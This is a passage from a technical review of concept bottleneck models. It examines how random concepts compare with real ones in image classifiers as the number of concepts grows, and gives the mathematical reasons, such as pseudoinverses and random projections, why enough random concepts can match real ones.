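The comparison has two limitations. First, Park had to disable Label-free CBM's filter for poorly matched concepts because it would have removed every shuffled concept. A developer using the standard method would therefore have noticed that something was wrong. Second, the test cannot show how much of the difference between the models is due to thresholding, because they were also trained differently. Label-free CBM fixes its concept layer before training the head, while the hard CBM trains both together, and the test did not include an ordinary soft CBM trained like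 the hard one.

Park also tested models trained on correct labels by replacing their predicted concepts with the true values. On CIFAR-10, correcting 50 concepts raised the hard CBM's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% and lowered Label-free CBM's from 86.7% to 77.8%. This supports the shuffling result, though less directly. Label-free CBM has no yes-or-no values to correct, so Park substituted the average score of training images with the same label, and some of the loss may come from this crude substitute.

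### Discarding half of the concepts

Some controls remove concepts and leave the labels of the others unchanged. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) compared discarding a random half of the concepts on CUB with discarding the most predictive half. They scored the extraneous information in individual concepts, where lower is better. A soft joint CBM scored 4.7 with the complete set, 13.0 without a random half and 16.3 without the most predictive half. Removing a random half gives a baseline for the effect of having fewer concepts, so the further rise to 16.3 reflects the importance of the concepts removed.

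This control tests the effect of an incomplete concept set. The remaining concepts keep their names and correct labels, so the control does not test whether meaningless concepts would suffice.

A toy task from Mahinpei and colleagues shows why missing concepts encourage leakage. There are three independent concepts, each present half the time, and the class is 1 if at least two are present. If a model has only the first two concepts, they determine the class when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the class depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy from the true values of the first two is 75%. Joint CBMs with these two concepts exceeded 90% when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less, and both concept scores contained some information about the missing concept.

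*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tests for leakage by removing a model's most important concepts, on the reasoning that a leaky model should lose accuracy slowly. Its worst-case baseline is a linear model with purely random concepts. With the most important 10% of its concepts removed, this model still had about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about 90% on a dataset of flowers.

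Galliamov and colleagues also ran a test closer to a random-concept control, replacing some CUB concepts with random ones. They measured class accuracy as they corrected more and more groups of concepts. For the soft joint CBM, accuracy averaged over these corrections fell from 54.4% with no random concepts to 46.1% with 32 and 32.1% with 64. It probably fell this much because correcting a random concept replaces its predicted score, which may carry class information, with a random value.

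### Trained concept layers and random projections

When a control uses random words or Gaussian directions, the concept layer is fixed before the head learns anything about the classes. The scores can carry only the information from the activations that those directions happen to preserve, and a single direction usually preserves little. A trained concept layer can leak through far fewer scores. Two were enough in the digit experiment and one on the knee X-rays, where joint training could adapt the score to the grade. A large gap between real and random words at small $K$ therefore does not rule out leakage from training.

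A hard CBM could fail with shuffled labels and still do well with arbitrary concepts that it can learn to recognise, so a fall to chance with shuffled labels does not show that a model needs meaningful concepts. Shuffled labels have no relation to the images, so the concept predictor has nothing to learn. The random hyperplanes were just as meaningless, but they gave similar images similar labels, and a model using 100 of those yes-or-no labels reached 78.3% accuracy.

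## How does the accuracy of random concepts change as the set grows?

A classifier with only a few random concepts is little more accurate than chance, while one with several hundred is often about as accurate as it would be with real concepts. The accuracy gap between real and random concepts therefore depends heavily on $K$, the number of concepts, and a researcher who measures it at a single $K$ could find a large gap or almost none.

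In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues varied the size of a random set, using the random hyperplanes on digit images. The advantage of soft scores over hard ones grew with the set, and they took this as a sign of growing leakage, but they had no real concepts to compare with the random ones at each size. Yan and colleagues made that comparison two years later, using concepts written by a language model.

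### Random phrases and bird attributes

The backbone was the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, with $d = 512$. CLIP scored how well the photograph matched each phrase, and a linear head took these concept scores as input. For the real concepts, Yan and colleagues asked GPT-3 which visual features help distinguish each class in a photo. Their random concepts were phrases of one to five English words.

On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, 512 random phrases reached 64.79% accuracy and 512 GPT-3 attributes reached 67.64%. Yan and colleagues say the two perform equally well, which slightly overstates the result, though the normalised gap is only 0.04. Halving the random set to 256 phrases lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy dropped sharply with 64 phrases, and with four it was 2.42%, compared with 12.98% for four GPT-3 attributes, a normalised gap of 0.85.

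The pattern was similar on seven other datasets:

| Dataset | Real, $K=4$ (%) | Random, $K=4$ (%) | Real, large $K$ (%) | Random, large $K$ (%) | Gap at large $K$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 12.98 | 2.42 | 67.64 | 64.79 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 60.30 | 31.26 | 93.67 | 92.81 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 16.13 | 10.17 | 77.55 | 77.40 | 0.15 |
| Flower | 28.92 | 3.33 | 90.78 | 90.20 | 0.58 |
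| Food-101 | 16.23 | 7.79 | 82.50 | 82.65 | −0.15 |
| Oxford Pets | 28.07 | 14.31 | 86.01 | 83.61 | 2.40 |
| Stanford Cars | 13.41 | 5.06 | 75.13 | 75.09 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-Animals | 8.81 | 3.78 | 75.75 | 75.12 | 0.63 |

The accuracy gap between GPT-3 attributes and random concepts averages 13.3 points with four concepts and 0.9 points with the large set. The large set has 512 concepts, except on Flower, Food-101 and Oxford Pets, where it is as long as the whole GPT-3 list. The GPT-3 attributes are just as meaningful in a long list, so the gap shrinks because a long list of meaningless phrases is a much better substitute for them than a short one.

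With large sets, Yan and colleagues' phrases combining random colours with "wings" did worse than random phrases. "Red wings" and "yellow wings" have similar text vectors, so their scores largely overlap and each additional phrase gives the head less new information. With small sets, the wings phrases did better, even though many of them probably fit no bird in the dataset. A set of concepts can therefore beat random words at small $K$ just by being about birds, even if nobody chose the concepts to describe the species.

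Real concepts can be redundant in the same way. Yan and colleagues used CLIP to score 312 human-designed CUB attributes and got 52.60% accuracy, about 12 points lower than with 512 random phrases. The difference in $K$ probably explains little of this, since 256 random phrases did nearly as well as 512. Many of the CUB attributes are colours and patterns of a few body parts, so their text vectors may be nearly as repetitive as those of the wings phrases. If so, a negative gap at large $K$ can reflect a lack of variety in the real concepts rather than a lack of meaning.

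Set size alone does not determine the gap. Wang and Paschke used 400 concepts on CUB and a CLIP backbone that also had 512 dimensions, and found a gap of 12.9 points, much larger than Yan and colleagues' results would suggest. The two studies took their real concepts from different lists and trained their heads separately, and either difference could have affected the gap.

### How selection widens the gap at small sizes

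Part of the gap at small $K$ can come from how researchers choose the real concepts. Yan and colleagues' method selects a short list of useful attributes from a long one. It first trains $K$ free vectors as a temporary concept layer, together with a head that predicts the class. A penalty keeps the free vectors close to the distribution of CLIP's text vectors. The method then replaces each free vector in turn with the nearest unused attribute on the GPT-3 list. The class labels guide the whole search because they determine where the free vectors end up.

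They compared this method with several others on CUB, always choosing from the same GPT-3 list:

| How the attributes were chosen | $K=8$ (%) | $K=16$ (%) | $K=32$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by class labels | 31.67 | 48.55 | 60.27 |
| Uniform random draw | 7.02 | 25.98 | 40.58 |
| Nearest to the centres of text-vector clusters | 16.83 | 21.02 | 32.76 |
| Highest average CLIP score | 4.73 | 9.72 | 18.00 |

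Every attribute in this table is real, yet at $K=32$ the label-guided set scores almost 20 points higher than the uniform draw. Selection probably also explains part of the gap at $K=4$ on CUB. Four GPT-3 attributes scored 12.98%, while eight drawn uniformly from the list scored only 7.02%, so the four were almost certainly not drawn at random.

The attributes with the highest average CLIP score did worst, perhaps because CLIP gives them high scores for nearly every bird. An attribute that fits all 200 species does not help tell them apart.

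How much selection matters depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 with 32 attributes, the label-guided search scored 66.30% and the uniform draw 64.34%, a difference of only about 2 points.

Selection can also make up for a list written for other classes. When Yan and colleagues selected 32 attributes from a list that GPT-3 had written for the classes of ImageNet, a large and varied image dataset, their classifier reached 60.41% accuracy on CUB. The list written for CUB's 200 bird species gave 60.27%. This shows that the attributes didn't have to be written for these particular species. But because ImageNet includes many birds, it doesn't show that irrelevant concepts are as good as relevant ones.

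They also asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features of each species. Eight attributes selected from this list scored 19.64%. That is well below the 31.67% for eight selected from the useful features, but well above the 7.02% for eight useful features drawn uniformly. (GPT-3 may not have followed the instruction strictly, so some of the "useless" features could have been informative.)

The selected attributes sometimes differ from those a birder would choose. Six of the 32 chosen for CUB mention a white throat, including both "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". A person with only 32 features for telling 200 species apart would be unlikely to include both, since they mean almost the same thing. The search may have kept both because their text vectors differ in a way that helped the head.

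In a separate test on CIFAR-10, crowd workers judged whether a label-guided set of four attributes or a uniformly drawn set would be more useful for classifying the images. They preferred the label-guided set 31.6% of the time and the uniform set 19.0% of the time, and saw no difference the other 49.4% of the time.

For a fair control, the researcher makes a pool of random phrases as large as the list of real concepts, runs the same search on both with the same class labels, and compares the two selected sets. If the pool is drawn from the whole English vocabulary, a search guided by bird labels may pick out phrases that mention feathers or beaks, making the "random" set relevant to the task. Letter strings or words from an unrelated field reduce this risk.

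The same applies to selection without class labels. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a post-hoc CBM that uses a multimodal language model to filter concepts for relevance, then picks an independent subset based on how well it reconstructs the backbone's image representations. The reconstruction step would probably help random phrases too, since it favours sets that preserve more of the activations. A control for this model should therefore include that step but omit the relevance filter, which would remove the random phrases.

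### Random directions in place of words

CLIP's text encoder learned to match text with images, so even a nonsensical phrase might produce a vector that is unusually useful for classifying images. Random Gaussian directions rule out this effect because they don't come from the text encoder.

Midavaine, Go and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the original experiments on post-hoc CBMs. They largely confirmed that these models preserve the accuracy of the original network, but could not reproduce the claim that people can edit them through their concepts. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, they also showed that post-hoc CBMs with random projections can be highly accurate. The finding that post-hoc CBMs preserve accuracy is therefore less informative, because arbitrary directions can do so too.

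Schmalwasser and colleagues used a similar set-up for a sweep over four datasets. They rescaled each random direction to length one and trained a linear head with an elastic-net penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero. The backbone was a ResNet-18 for CUB and CLIP's ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The fourth dataset, Elements, contains synthetic images of shapes with various colours and textures, and its backbone was a five-layer convolutional network.

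On all four datasets, accuracy rose with $K$ and approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues then compared the random directions with post-hoc CBMs, Label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs, whose concepts came from labelled image datasets, a knowledge graph or GPT-3.5. The trained concept layers were only marginally more accurate than random directions at the same $K$. Random concepts can therefore come close to the accuracy of trained concept layers without a text encoder.

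To measure how much of the activations the random concept layer preserved, Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder for each $K$ in the sweep to reconstruct the backbone's activations $z$ from the $K$ random scores. As $K$ grew, the decoder's mean squared error fell steadily and classification accuracy rose. This fits the idea that a large random set works by passing the activations on to the head. It does not show that the head reconstructs every activation, because a classifier needs only the information that separates the classes.

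The comparison measures the accuracy of random directions across a range of set sizes, but measures each trained model only at the size of its own concept list. Random directions compete with trained concept layers at the sizes developers used, but the results don't show how the two would compare if developers cut those lists to a handful of concepts, where Yan and colleagues found much larger gaps.

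### Reading the curve

The most informative plot shows accuracy against $K$, with one curve for real concepts, one for random concepts and a flat line for the linear probe. Repeated random draws matter most at small $K$, where one phrase that happens to be predictive can raise accuracy a lot.

The point where the random curve levels off shows how many arbitrary scores the head needs before more of them stop helping. If it levels off near the probe, the random scores give the head nearly everything that a linear classifier can use. There is then little room for real concepts to do better. On CIFAR-100, a classifier that Yan and colleagues trained on CLIP's visual features scored 79.30%, while the large set of random phrases scored 77.40%. Real concepts could have added only about 2 points before reaching the same level, even if every score had been perfectly faithful. On ImageNet-Animals,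 there was only 0.19 points of room. (GPT-3 attributes slightly exceeded the classifier there, so the ceiling is approximate.)

If the random curve levels off well below the probe's accuracy, the head is getting too little information or can't use all of it. The random concepts may be too similar, like the wings phrases. A strong penalty may also be keeping the head from using enough of them, or the head may need more training. A researcher should check these possibilities before attributing a remaining gap to the meanings of the real concepts.

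A single value of $K$ is not enough because the gap in points usually rises and then falls as $K$ grows. With very few concepts, both models may be close to chance, so neither can be far ahead, and with very many, both are close to the probe's accuracy. The value of $K$ at which the gap is largest depends on the dataset, the backbone and the selection method. Comparing one method's gap at 50 concepts with another's at 500 is therefore weak evidence of which has the more meaningful concepts.

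Accuracy at a given $K$ also depends on the backbone. With 32 label-guided attributes on CUB, Yan and colleagues measured accuracies from 56.06% to 82.60% across eight CLIP-style models. A set that is too small for one backbone may be enough for another, so a researcher needs to repeat the sweep after changing the backbone.

The curves can also be compared by how many random concepts it takes to match the accuracy of a given number of real ones. On CUB, 32 label-guided attributes scored 60.27%. Random phrases probably scored well below that at 64 and had passed it by 512, so matching the attributes took between two and 16 times as many random phrases. This ratio still distinguishes the two kinds of concept after the accuracy gap has closed. However, it includes the benefit of selection, so this comparison also requires a random set chosen in the same way.

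A gap at small $K$, after equal selection, shows that the real concepts provide more usable class information per score than the random ones, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a short explanation. It doesn't show that a score tracks the feature it is named after. A direction called "white throat" might separate species by size or photo background and still be far more useful than one called "pizza".

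If random concepts do as well as the chosen ones, and both models are well above chance, that is more worrying at small $K$ than at large $K$. A large set of random concepts can pass on most of the information in the activations, so even good concepts may have no advantage in accuracy. With a small set, relevant concepts should usually help. If they don't, the list may be badly chosen, the scores may not track their concepts, or the task may be so easy that a few arbitrary scores are enough.

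### Random words without a trained head

Random words can also match the accuracy of real descriptions in a classifier with no trained head, for a different reason. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waffle", and choosing the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the task. DCLIP adds descriptions written by GPT-3 to the class name, such as "which has a round shape", and averages the image's similarity to all the resulting prompts. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) later replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m", and called the method WaffleCLIP.

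Averaged over eight datasets with the ViT-B/32 backbone, WaffleCLIP scored 58.57% and DCLIP, which uses descriptions from GPT-3, scored 58.56%. Using only the class name gave 57.34%. DCLIP did slightly better than WaffleCLIP with two other backbones, scoring 69.14% against 68.95% on ViT-L/14 and 54.77% against 54.20% on ResNet-50.

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to averaging over many prompts. Write $v$ for the image's vector and $t_{c,1}, \dots, t_{c,n}$ for the vectors of the $n$ prompts for class $c$, all scaled to length one. The score for the class is

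$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v \cdot t_{c,i} \;=\; v \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_{c,i}\right).$$

Averaging the similarities is therefore the same as comparing the image with the average of the class's prompt vectors. Every prompt for "waffle" contains the class name, so its vector combines information about waffles with the effects of the particular wording. When the extra words vary at random, many of their effects cancel out in the average and what the prompts have in common remains, whereas the plain prompt is used alone, so the effects of its wording don't cancel.

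Several variations on the experiment support this account:

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy on eight datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56 |
| The same random set of GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of another class | 55.03 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |

Giving every class the same descriptions kept most of the benefit, even though the descriptions were no longer specific to any class. Using the single best-matching description instead of the average removed the benefit. On a wider set of 11 datasets, this change lowered DCLIP's accuracy from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% for class names alone. If the improvement had come mainly from the content of the descriptions, the best match should have worked well too.

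Adding random noise directly to the plain prompt's vector did not help either. Small amounts left accuracy unchanged, and larger amounts lowered it. This makes sense if averaging works by cancelling the quirks of a particular wording, because noise centred on the plain prompt's vector averages back to roughly the same direction, quirks included. Changing the words gives different vectors, whose average can lie closer to the images of the class.

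The fourth row of the table shows that CLIP does respond to meaning. Descriptions of another class are wrong in a consistent direction, so averaging doesn't cancel their effect. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, swapping the descriptions lowered accuracy from 43.29% to 33.63%. On CUB, a dataset of bird images, accuracy was 52.47% with the correct descriptions and 52.52% with the swapped ones, so the descriptions contributed almost nothing specific to each species.

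Roth and colleagues also found that meaning helps when it resolves an ambiguity. "Boxer" could be a dog or an athlete, and "a photo of a breed: a boxer" makes clear that it is the dog. Adding a general category to the plain prompts raised the average from 57.34% to 58.96%, more than either GPT-3's descriptions or random words did. Combining WaffleCLIP with these categories gave 59.47%, and adding GPT-3's descriptions as well gave 60.21%. On three further datasets, however, adding the descriptions gave no improvement (51.67%, compared with 51.78% without them). The descriptions also changed more of CLIP's individual predictions than random words did, so the two kinds of text have different effects even when their overall accuracies are almost identical.

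WaffleCLIP's results depend much less on the size of the random set. Even one pair of random descriptions, one made of words and one of characters, beat the plain prompt, and between 4 and 15 pairs were enough for competitive accuracy. Adding more pairs helped progressively less because further descriptions only refine the average. In a concept-based classifier, by contrast, each random phrase adds a separate score that the head can use, so accuracy can keep rising across hundreds of phrases.

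WaffleCLIP's prompts contain the class name, while the random concepts in a control contain no information about the classes and depend on a trained head, so WaffleCLIP is not evidence that a concept-based classifier leaks. Yan and colleagues used CLIP to classify images from GPT-3's attributes alone, with neither a class name nor a trained head. On Stanford Cars, this gave 5.42% accuracy, compared with 57.87% for class names. The random phrases that reached 75.09% on the same dataset had a head trained on labelled photographs of the cars.

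## Why can enough random concepts do the work of real ones?

Each concept score in a linear concept layer is a weighted sum of the backbone's activations. Given enough different sums, a trained head can undo the weighting and compute whatever a linear probe on the activations would, regardless of what the concepts are called. The number of random concepts needed depends on the number of activations, how they vary from image to image and how much the concepts overlap.

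### Two activations and two meaningless concepts

Suppose a backbone has only two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a linear probe recognises cardinals by the score $z_1 + 2z_2$. A developer inserts a concept layer with two meaningless concepts:

$$A = 2z_1 + z_2, \qquad B = z_1 - z_2.$$

The head receives only $A$ and $B$, but subtracting one from the other gives

$$A - B = z_1 + 2z_2,$$

which is exactly the probe's score. For an image with $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 1$, for example, $A$ is 7 and $B$ is 2. Their difference is 5, and so is the probe's score. The explanation would be that the bird is a cardinal because it has a lot of $A$ and little of $B$, although neither describes anything.

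The head could match any other linear probe as well, because the two scores determine both activations: $z_1 = (A+B)/3$ and $z_2 = (A-2B)/3$. This only requires that neither concept is a multiple of the other. If $B$ were $4z_1 + 2z_2$, it would always be twice $A$ and would add no information.

With $d$ activations, the same trick works if $W_c$ has $d$ linearly independent rows, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. There is then a matrix $W_c^{+}$, the pseudoinverse, for which $W_c^{+}W_c$ is the identity. If $V$ is the probe's matrix, the head $W_F = V W_c^{+}$ gives

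$$W_F W_c\,z = V W_c^{+} W_c\,z = V z.$$

Any $d$ random Gaussian rows are linearly independent with probability 1, so they span the $d$-dimensional embedding space, as do any $d$ linearly independent real concepts. With soft scores and an unrestricted linear head, a perfectly faithful list and a random list therefore allow the same set of classifiers once each contains $d$ independent directions. Concept lists can easily be this long. LaBo's default of 50 concepts per class gives 10,000 concepts for the 200 bird species in CUB, while the CLIP backbone in the attribute experiments of Yan and colleagues has 512 dimensions.

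When $K$ is smaller than $d$, the head can match the probe exactly only if the rows of $V$ are weighted sums of the concept rows. A probe for ten classes has ten rows, so ten well-chosen concepts could match it, but ten random ones almost certainly would not. Selecting concepts with class labels favours the directions used by the probe, which helps explain why this selection matters so much in small sets.

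### How the error shrinks as concepts are added

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how close random concepts come to the probe when there are fewer than $d$ of them. Take a single class, for which the probe's score is $f(z) = w \cdot z + b$. Fill $W_c$ with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, fit the best possible linear head, and measure the mean squared difference between the head's score and the probe's. Averaged over draws of $W_c$, this error satisfies

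$$E(K) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{K}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2, & K < d,\\[2mm] 0, & K \ge d. \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix, which is their variance along the direction in which they vary most. The theorem assumes that the activations vary at least slightly in every direction.

The proof has four steps:

1. The head's score is itself a weighted sum of the activations, with some weight vector $v$. The head's constant term removes any average difference from the probe, so the remaining error is the variance of $(w - v)\cdot z$, which is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w - v\rVert^2$.
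2. The vector $v$ can be any weighted sum of the $K$ concept rows, so it can lie anywhere in the $K$-dimensional subspace that they span. The closest it can get to $w$ leaves only the part of $w$ perpendicular to that subspace.
3. A standard normal distribution favours no direction, so the subspace is equally likely to have any orientation. The average is therefore the same if the subspace stays fixed, as the first $K$ coordinates, and $w$ rotates at random.
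4. After a random rotation, each of the $d$ coordinates of $w$ has the same expected square, $\lVert w\rVert^2/d$. The $d-K$ coordinates outside the subspace add up to $(1 - K/d)\lVert w\rVert^2$.

In the two-dimensional example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the score $z_1 + 2z_2$ has variance 5. The best head has an error of 1.8 using $A$ alone and 4.5 using $B$ alone. A single random direction would leave an error of 2.5 on average, half the variance, as the formula gives for $K=1$ and $d=2$.

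For a backbone with $d = 512$, the factor $1 - K/d$ is:

| $K$ | $1 - K/d$ |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.875 |
| 256 | 0.5 |
| 512 | 0 |

These figures apply to the error in the class scores. The theorem doesn't bound accuracy, which can stay high even when the scores are quite wrong. For example, if the probe gives "cardinal" a score of 9 and the next species 4, an error of 1 in each score doesn't change the prediction, but a tiny error could if the scores were 5.1 and 5.0. On CUB, halving the number of random phrases from 512 to 256 reduced accuracy only slightly, although the factor for Gaussian directions rises from 0 to 0.5.

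The bound can also be very loose, because it uses the largest variance of the activations, $\lambda_{\max}$, for every direction. Suppose the probe relies on directions in which the variance is a hundredth of $\lambda_{\max}$. A head that ignored the image and always gave the average score would have an error of $0.01\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$. The bound at $K = 64$ is $0.875\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is 87.5 times larger and therefore not useful for such a probe.

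A simpler head than the optimal one makes it easier to see why meaningless scores add up to something useful. Write $r_k$ for the $k$-th random row and give each concept a weight equal to its agreement with the probe, $r_k \cdot w$, divided by $K$. The head's score is then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k\cdot w)(r_k\cdot z),$$

and its average over random draws is exactly $w\cdot z$. Each concept contributes a very noisy estimate of the probe's score, and the noise partly cancels in the sum. The typical error that remains is roughly $\lVert w\rVert\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt{K}$, or about 12% of $\lVert w\rVert\lVert z\rVert$ with 64 concepts and 6% with 256. That may be good enough to separate a bird from a truck, but two similar sparrows may have scores that differ by less. A trained head can do better than this one because it can also correct for the overlaps between concepts.

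### Why fewer than $d$ concepts can be enough

How many concepts are enough depends on the number of dimensions in which the activations vary, which is usually smaller than the number of activations. Suppose the backbone in the first example had a third activation that always equalled $z_1 + z_2$. $A$ and $B$ would still determine all three activations, since the third is $(2A - B)/3$.

Schmalwasser and colleagues turn this into an exact reconstruction under three assumptions:

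- The activations lie in an $m$-dimensional linear subspace, so that $z = Us$, where $U$ is a $d \times m$ matrix with perpendicular columns of length one and $s$ is a vector of $m$ numbers.
- The original classifier is linear up to its final softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities.
- The concept scores are $c = \sigma(W_c z)$, where $W_c$ is a random Gaussian matrix with $K \ge m$ rows and $\sigma$ is an invertible function, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

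Undoing $\sigma$ gives $\sigma^{-1}(c) = W_c z = (W_c U)s$. The matrix $W_c U$ has $K$ rows and only $m$ columns, and with probability 1 its columns are independent. Its pseudoinverse therefore recovers $s$, and multiplying by $U$ recovers the activations:

$$z = U\,(W_c U)^{+}\,\sigma^{-1}(c).$$

The head can then apply the original classifier to $z$. If the activations span only 50 of 512 dimensions, 50 random concepts are enough to reproduce every prediction.

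When $\sigma$ is the identity, as it is for plain dot products, this whole head is a single matrix. When $\sigma$ is a hyperbolic tangent, the head must first undo it, which an ordinary linear head cannot do. (A nonlinear concept encoder that discards information would block the reconstruction altogether.)

The reconstruction proves that a suitable head exists, but training may not find it. Real activations also lie near a subspace at best. If they lay exactly in an $m$-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured would reach zero at $K = m$ with an ideal decoder. If they instead vary a lot in some directions and a little in many others, random concepts soon capture most of the variation but not all of it.

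### Preserving distances

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) helps answer the same question using distances. Projecting $P$ points from a high-dimensional space onto $K$ random directions, then rescaling, nearly preserves the distances between all pairs of points if $K$ is large enough. Two photographs therefore have similar random scores when their activations are similar, and very different scores when their activations are very different.

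Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, give a version with explicit constants. For a small fractional error $\epsilon$ and a probability of failure $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$K \ge \frac{8\ln P + 4\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The chance that a random projection changes the distance between two given points by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ is at most about $2e^{-K\epsilon^2/4}$. Adding up this chance over all pairs of points gives the formula. Because the chance shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows, $K$ has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points, and it does not depend on $d$.

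The guarantee is weak at the sizes used in concept-based classifiers. For the 11,788 photographs in CUB, with an error of 20% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,400 random directions, far more than the backbone's 512 dimensions. But the guarantee covers all of the roughly 69 million distances at once. With $K$ Gaussian directions, a single distance typically changes by only about $1/\sqrt{2K}$ of its length, which is 9% for 64 directions and 4% for 256.

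Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) had already connected the lemma to concept scores, though only in passing, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They needed synthetic data with a known amount of leakage and used random projections to imitate the opaque way a CBM may form its scores. They noted that such projections preserve the relative positions of the data with high probability. They also noted that projecting $b$ features onto more than $b$ concepts leaves the data in a $b$-dimensional subspace, so further concepts add no new dimensions. This is one reason the accuracy of random concepts levels off.

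Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument from a finite set of images to every activation vector the backbone could produce. They assume that these vectors lie on or near a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface, whose dimension $m$ is much smaller than $d$. A version of the lemma for manifolds then says that the number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows as

$$K = O\!\left(\frac{m\,\log\!\left(d\,V R\,\tau^{-1}\epsilon^{-1}\right)\log\!\left(p^{-1}\right)}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

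where $p$ is the probability of failure, $V$ is the manifold's volume, $1/\tau$ limits how sharply it bends and $R$ describes how many small patches it takes to cover it. The required $K$ grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. Doubling the width of the backbone would therefore barely change it, as long as the manifold stayed equally simple.

The formula gives a rate of growth, not the number of concepts a real model needs. Lahiri and colleagues report that the original bound had constants of around 3,000. Their own approximate bounds, for randomly generated manifolds, are more than 100 times tighter. Schmalwasser and colleagues stress that the manifold assumption has empirical support but may fail in some settings.

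The result is also difficult to apply to ordinary CBMs because most have linear heads. It guarantees that the scores retain the information, so a sufficiently flexible head could use it, but a linear head may be unable to. A low-dimensional curved manifold can still spread over many linear directions. A circle, for instance, is one-dimensional, but its points vary along two perpendicular axes, and one linear score cannot reproduce both coordinates. For a linear head, the number of linear directions with substantial variation matters more than the manifold's dimension.

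In another respect, preserving distances is much more than a linear head needs. If activations lie in a 20-dimensional linear subspace, 20 random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. A bound from Lahiri and colleagues for such subspaces requires about 35,000 to keep all distances within 20% of their original values with a 1% chance of failure, though they note that fewer can be enough. Most of the difference arises because the lemma requires the raw scores themselves to preserve distances, whereas a linear head can correct for distortion in the scores.

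The correction becomes easier with extra concepts. If $K$ is exactly $m$, a random projection usually squashes some direction of the subspace almost flat, and the head has to magnify it again, along with any noise. A standard approximation for Gaussian matrices puts the ratio of the greatest stretch to the least at

$$\frac{\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{K} - \sqrt{m}}.$$

With four times as many concepts as dimensions, the ratio is only 3, so in practice the useful number of random concepts is likely a few times $m$, which may still be well below $d$.

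### Do random words behave like random directions?

The theorem and the reconstruction use Gaussian directions, but most random-concept controls use words. Yan and colleagues conjecture that random phrases do so well because their CLIP text vectors are "nearly orthogonal bases", meaning nearly perpendicular to one another. If $d$ text vectors of length one were exactly perpendicular, they would form a new set of axes, and projecting an image onto them would lose no information.

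The evidence contradicts the conjecture as stated. The usual measure of how closely two vectors align is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. Two random Gaussian vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) computed the cosines between all pairs of 5,000 image captions encoded by CLIP. The average was 0.51, an angle of about 59 degrees, and the smallest of some 12.5 million values was 0.01. Every pair was less than 90 degrees apart, so the text vectors all lie inside a narrow cone.

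The average for random phrases could differ from the average for captions. However, Liang and colleagues also found cones in untrained networks and with random noise as input. They attribute the effect mainly to the structure of deep networks, so it probably applies to random phrases too.

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) examines the same ViT-B/32 version of CLIP as Yan and colleagues. It reports that the text vectors, before CLIP rescales them to length one, form a tilted, hollow ellipsoid whose centre is 1.03 times as far from the origin as it typically is from the shell. That offset implies an average cosine of about $1.03^2/(1.03^2 + 1) = 0.51$, which agrees with the figure from Liang and colleagues. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) also describes CLIP's vectors as significantly uneven in their directions.

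The paper that Yan and colleagues cite does not support near-orthogonality either. In *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, Wang, Dong and Shang (2021) studied language models such as BERT, not CLIP, and found that word vectors share a dominant direction. In BERT, the dot product of two different words' vectors averaged 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a vector with itself, a ratio that corresponds to a cosine of nearly 0.4. They also found that the coordinates of BERT's vectors are almost uncorrelated, but vectors with uncorrelated coordinates can still point in similar directions.

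Random phrases can work anyway, because a head needs independent directions and has no need for perpendicular ones. The concepts $A$ and $B$ in the first example have a cosine of 0.32, and the head still recovered the probe's score exactly. The part that all text vectors share causes no difficulty in principle either. Write each text vector as $t_k = \mu + e_k$, where $\mu$ is the average text vector and $e_k$ is what distinguishes phrase $k$. The difference between two scores is

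$$t_j \cdot z - t_k \cdot z = (e_j - e_k)\cdot z,$$

so the shared part cancels whenever the head subtracts one score from another. A set of 512 varied phrases will normally contain 512 independent directions, or very nearly.

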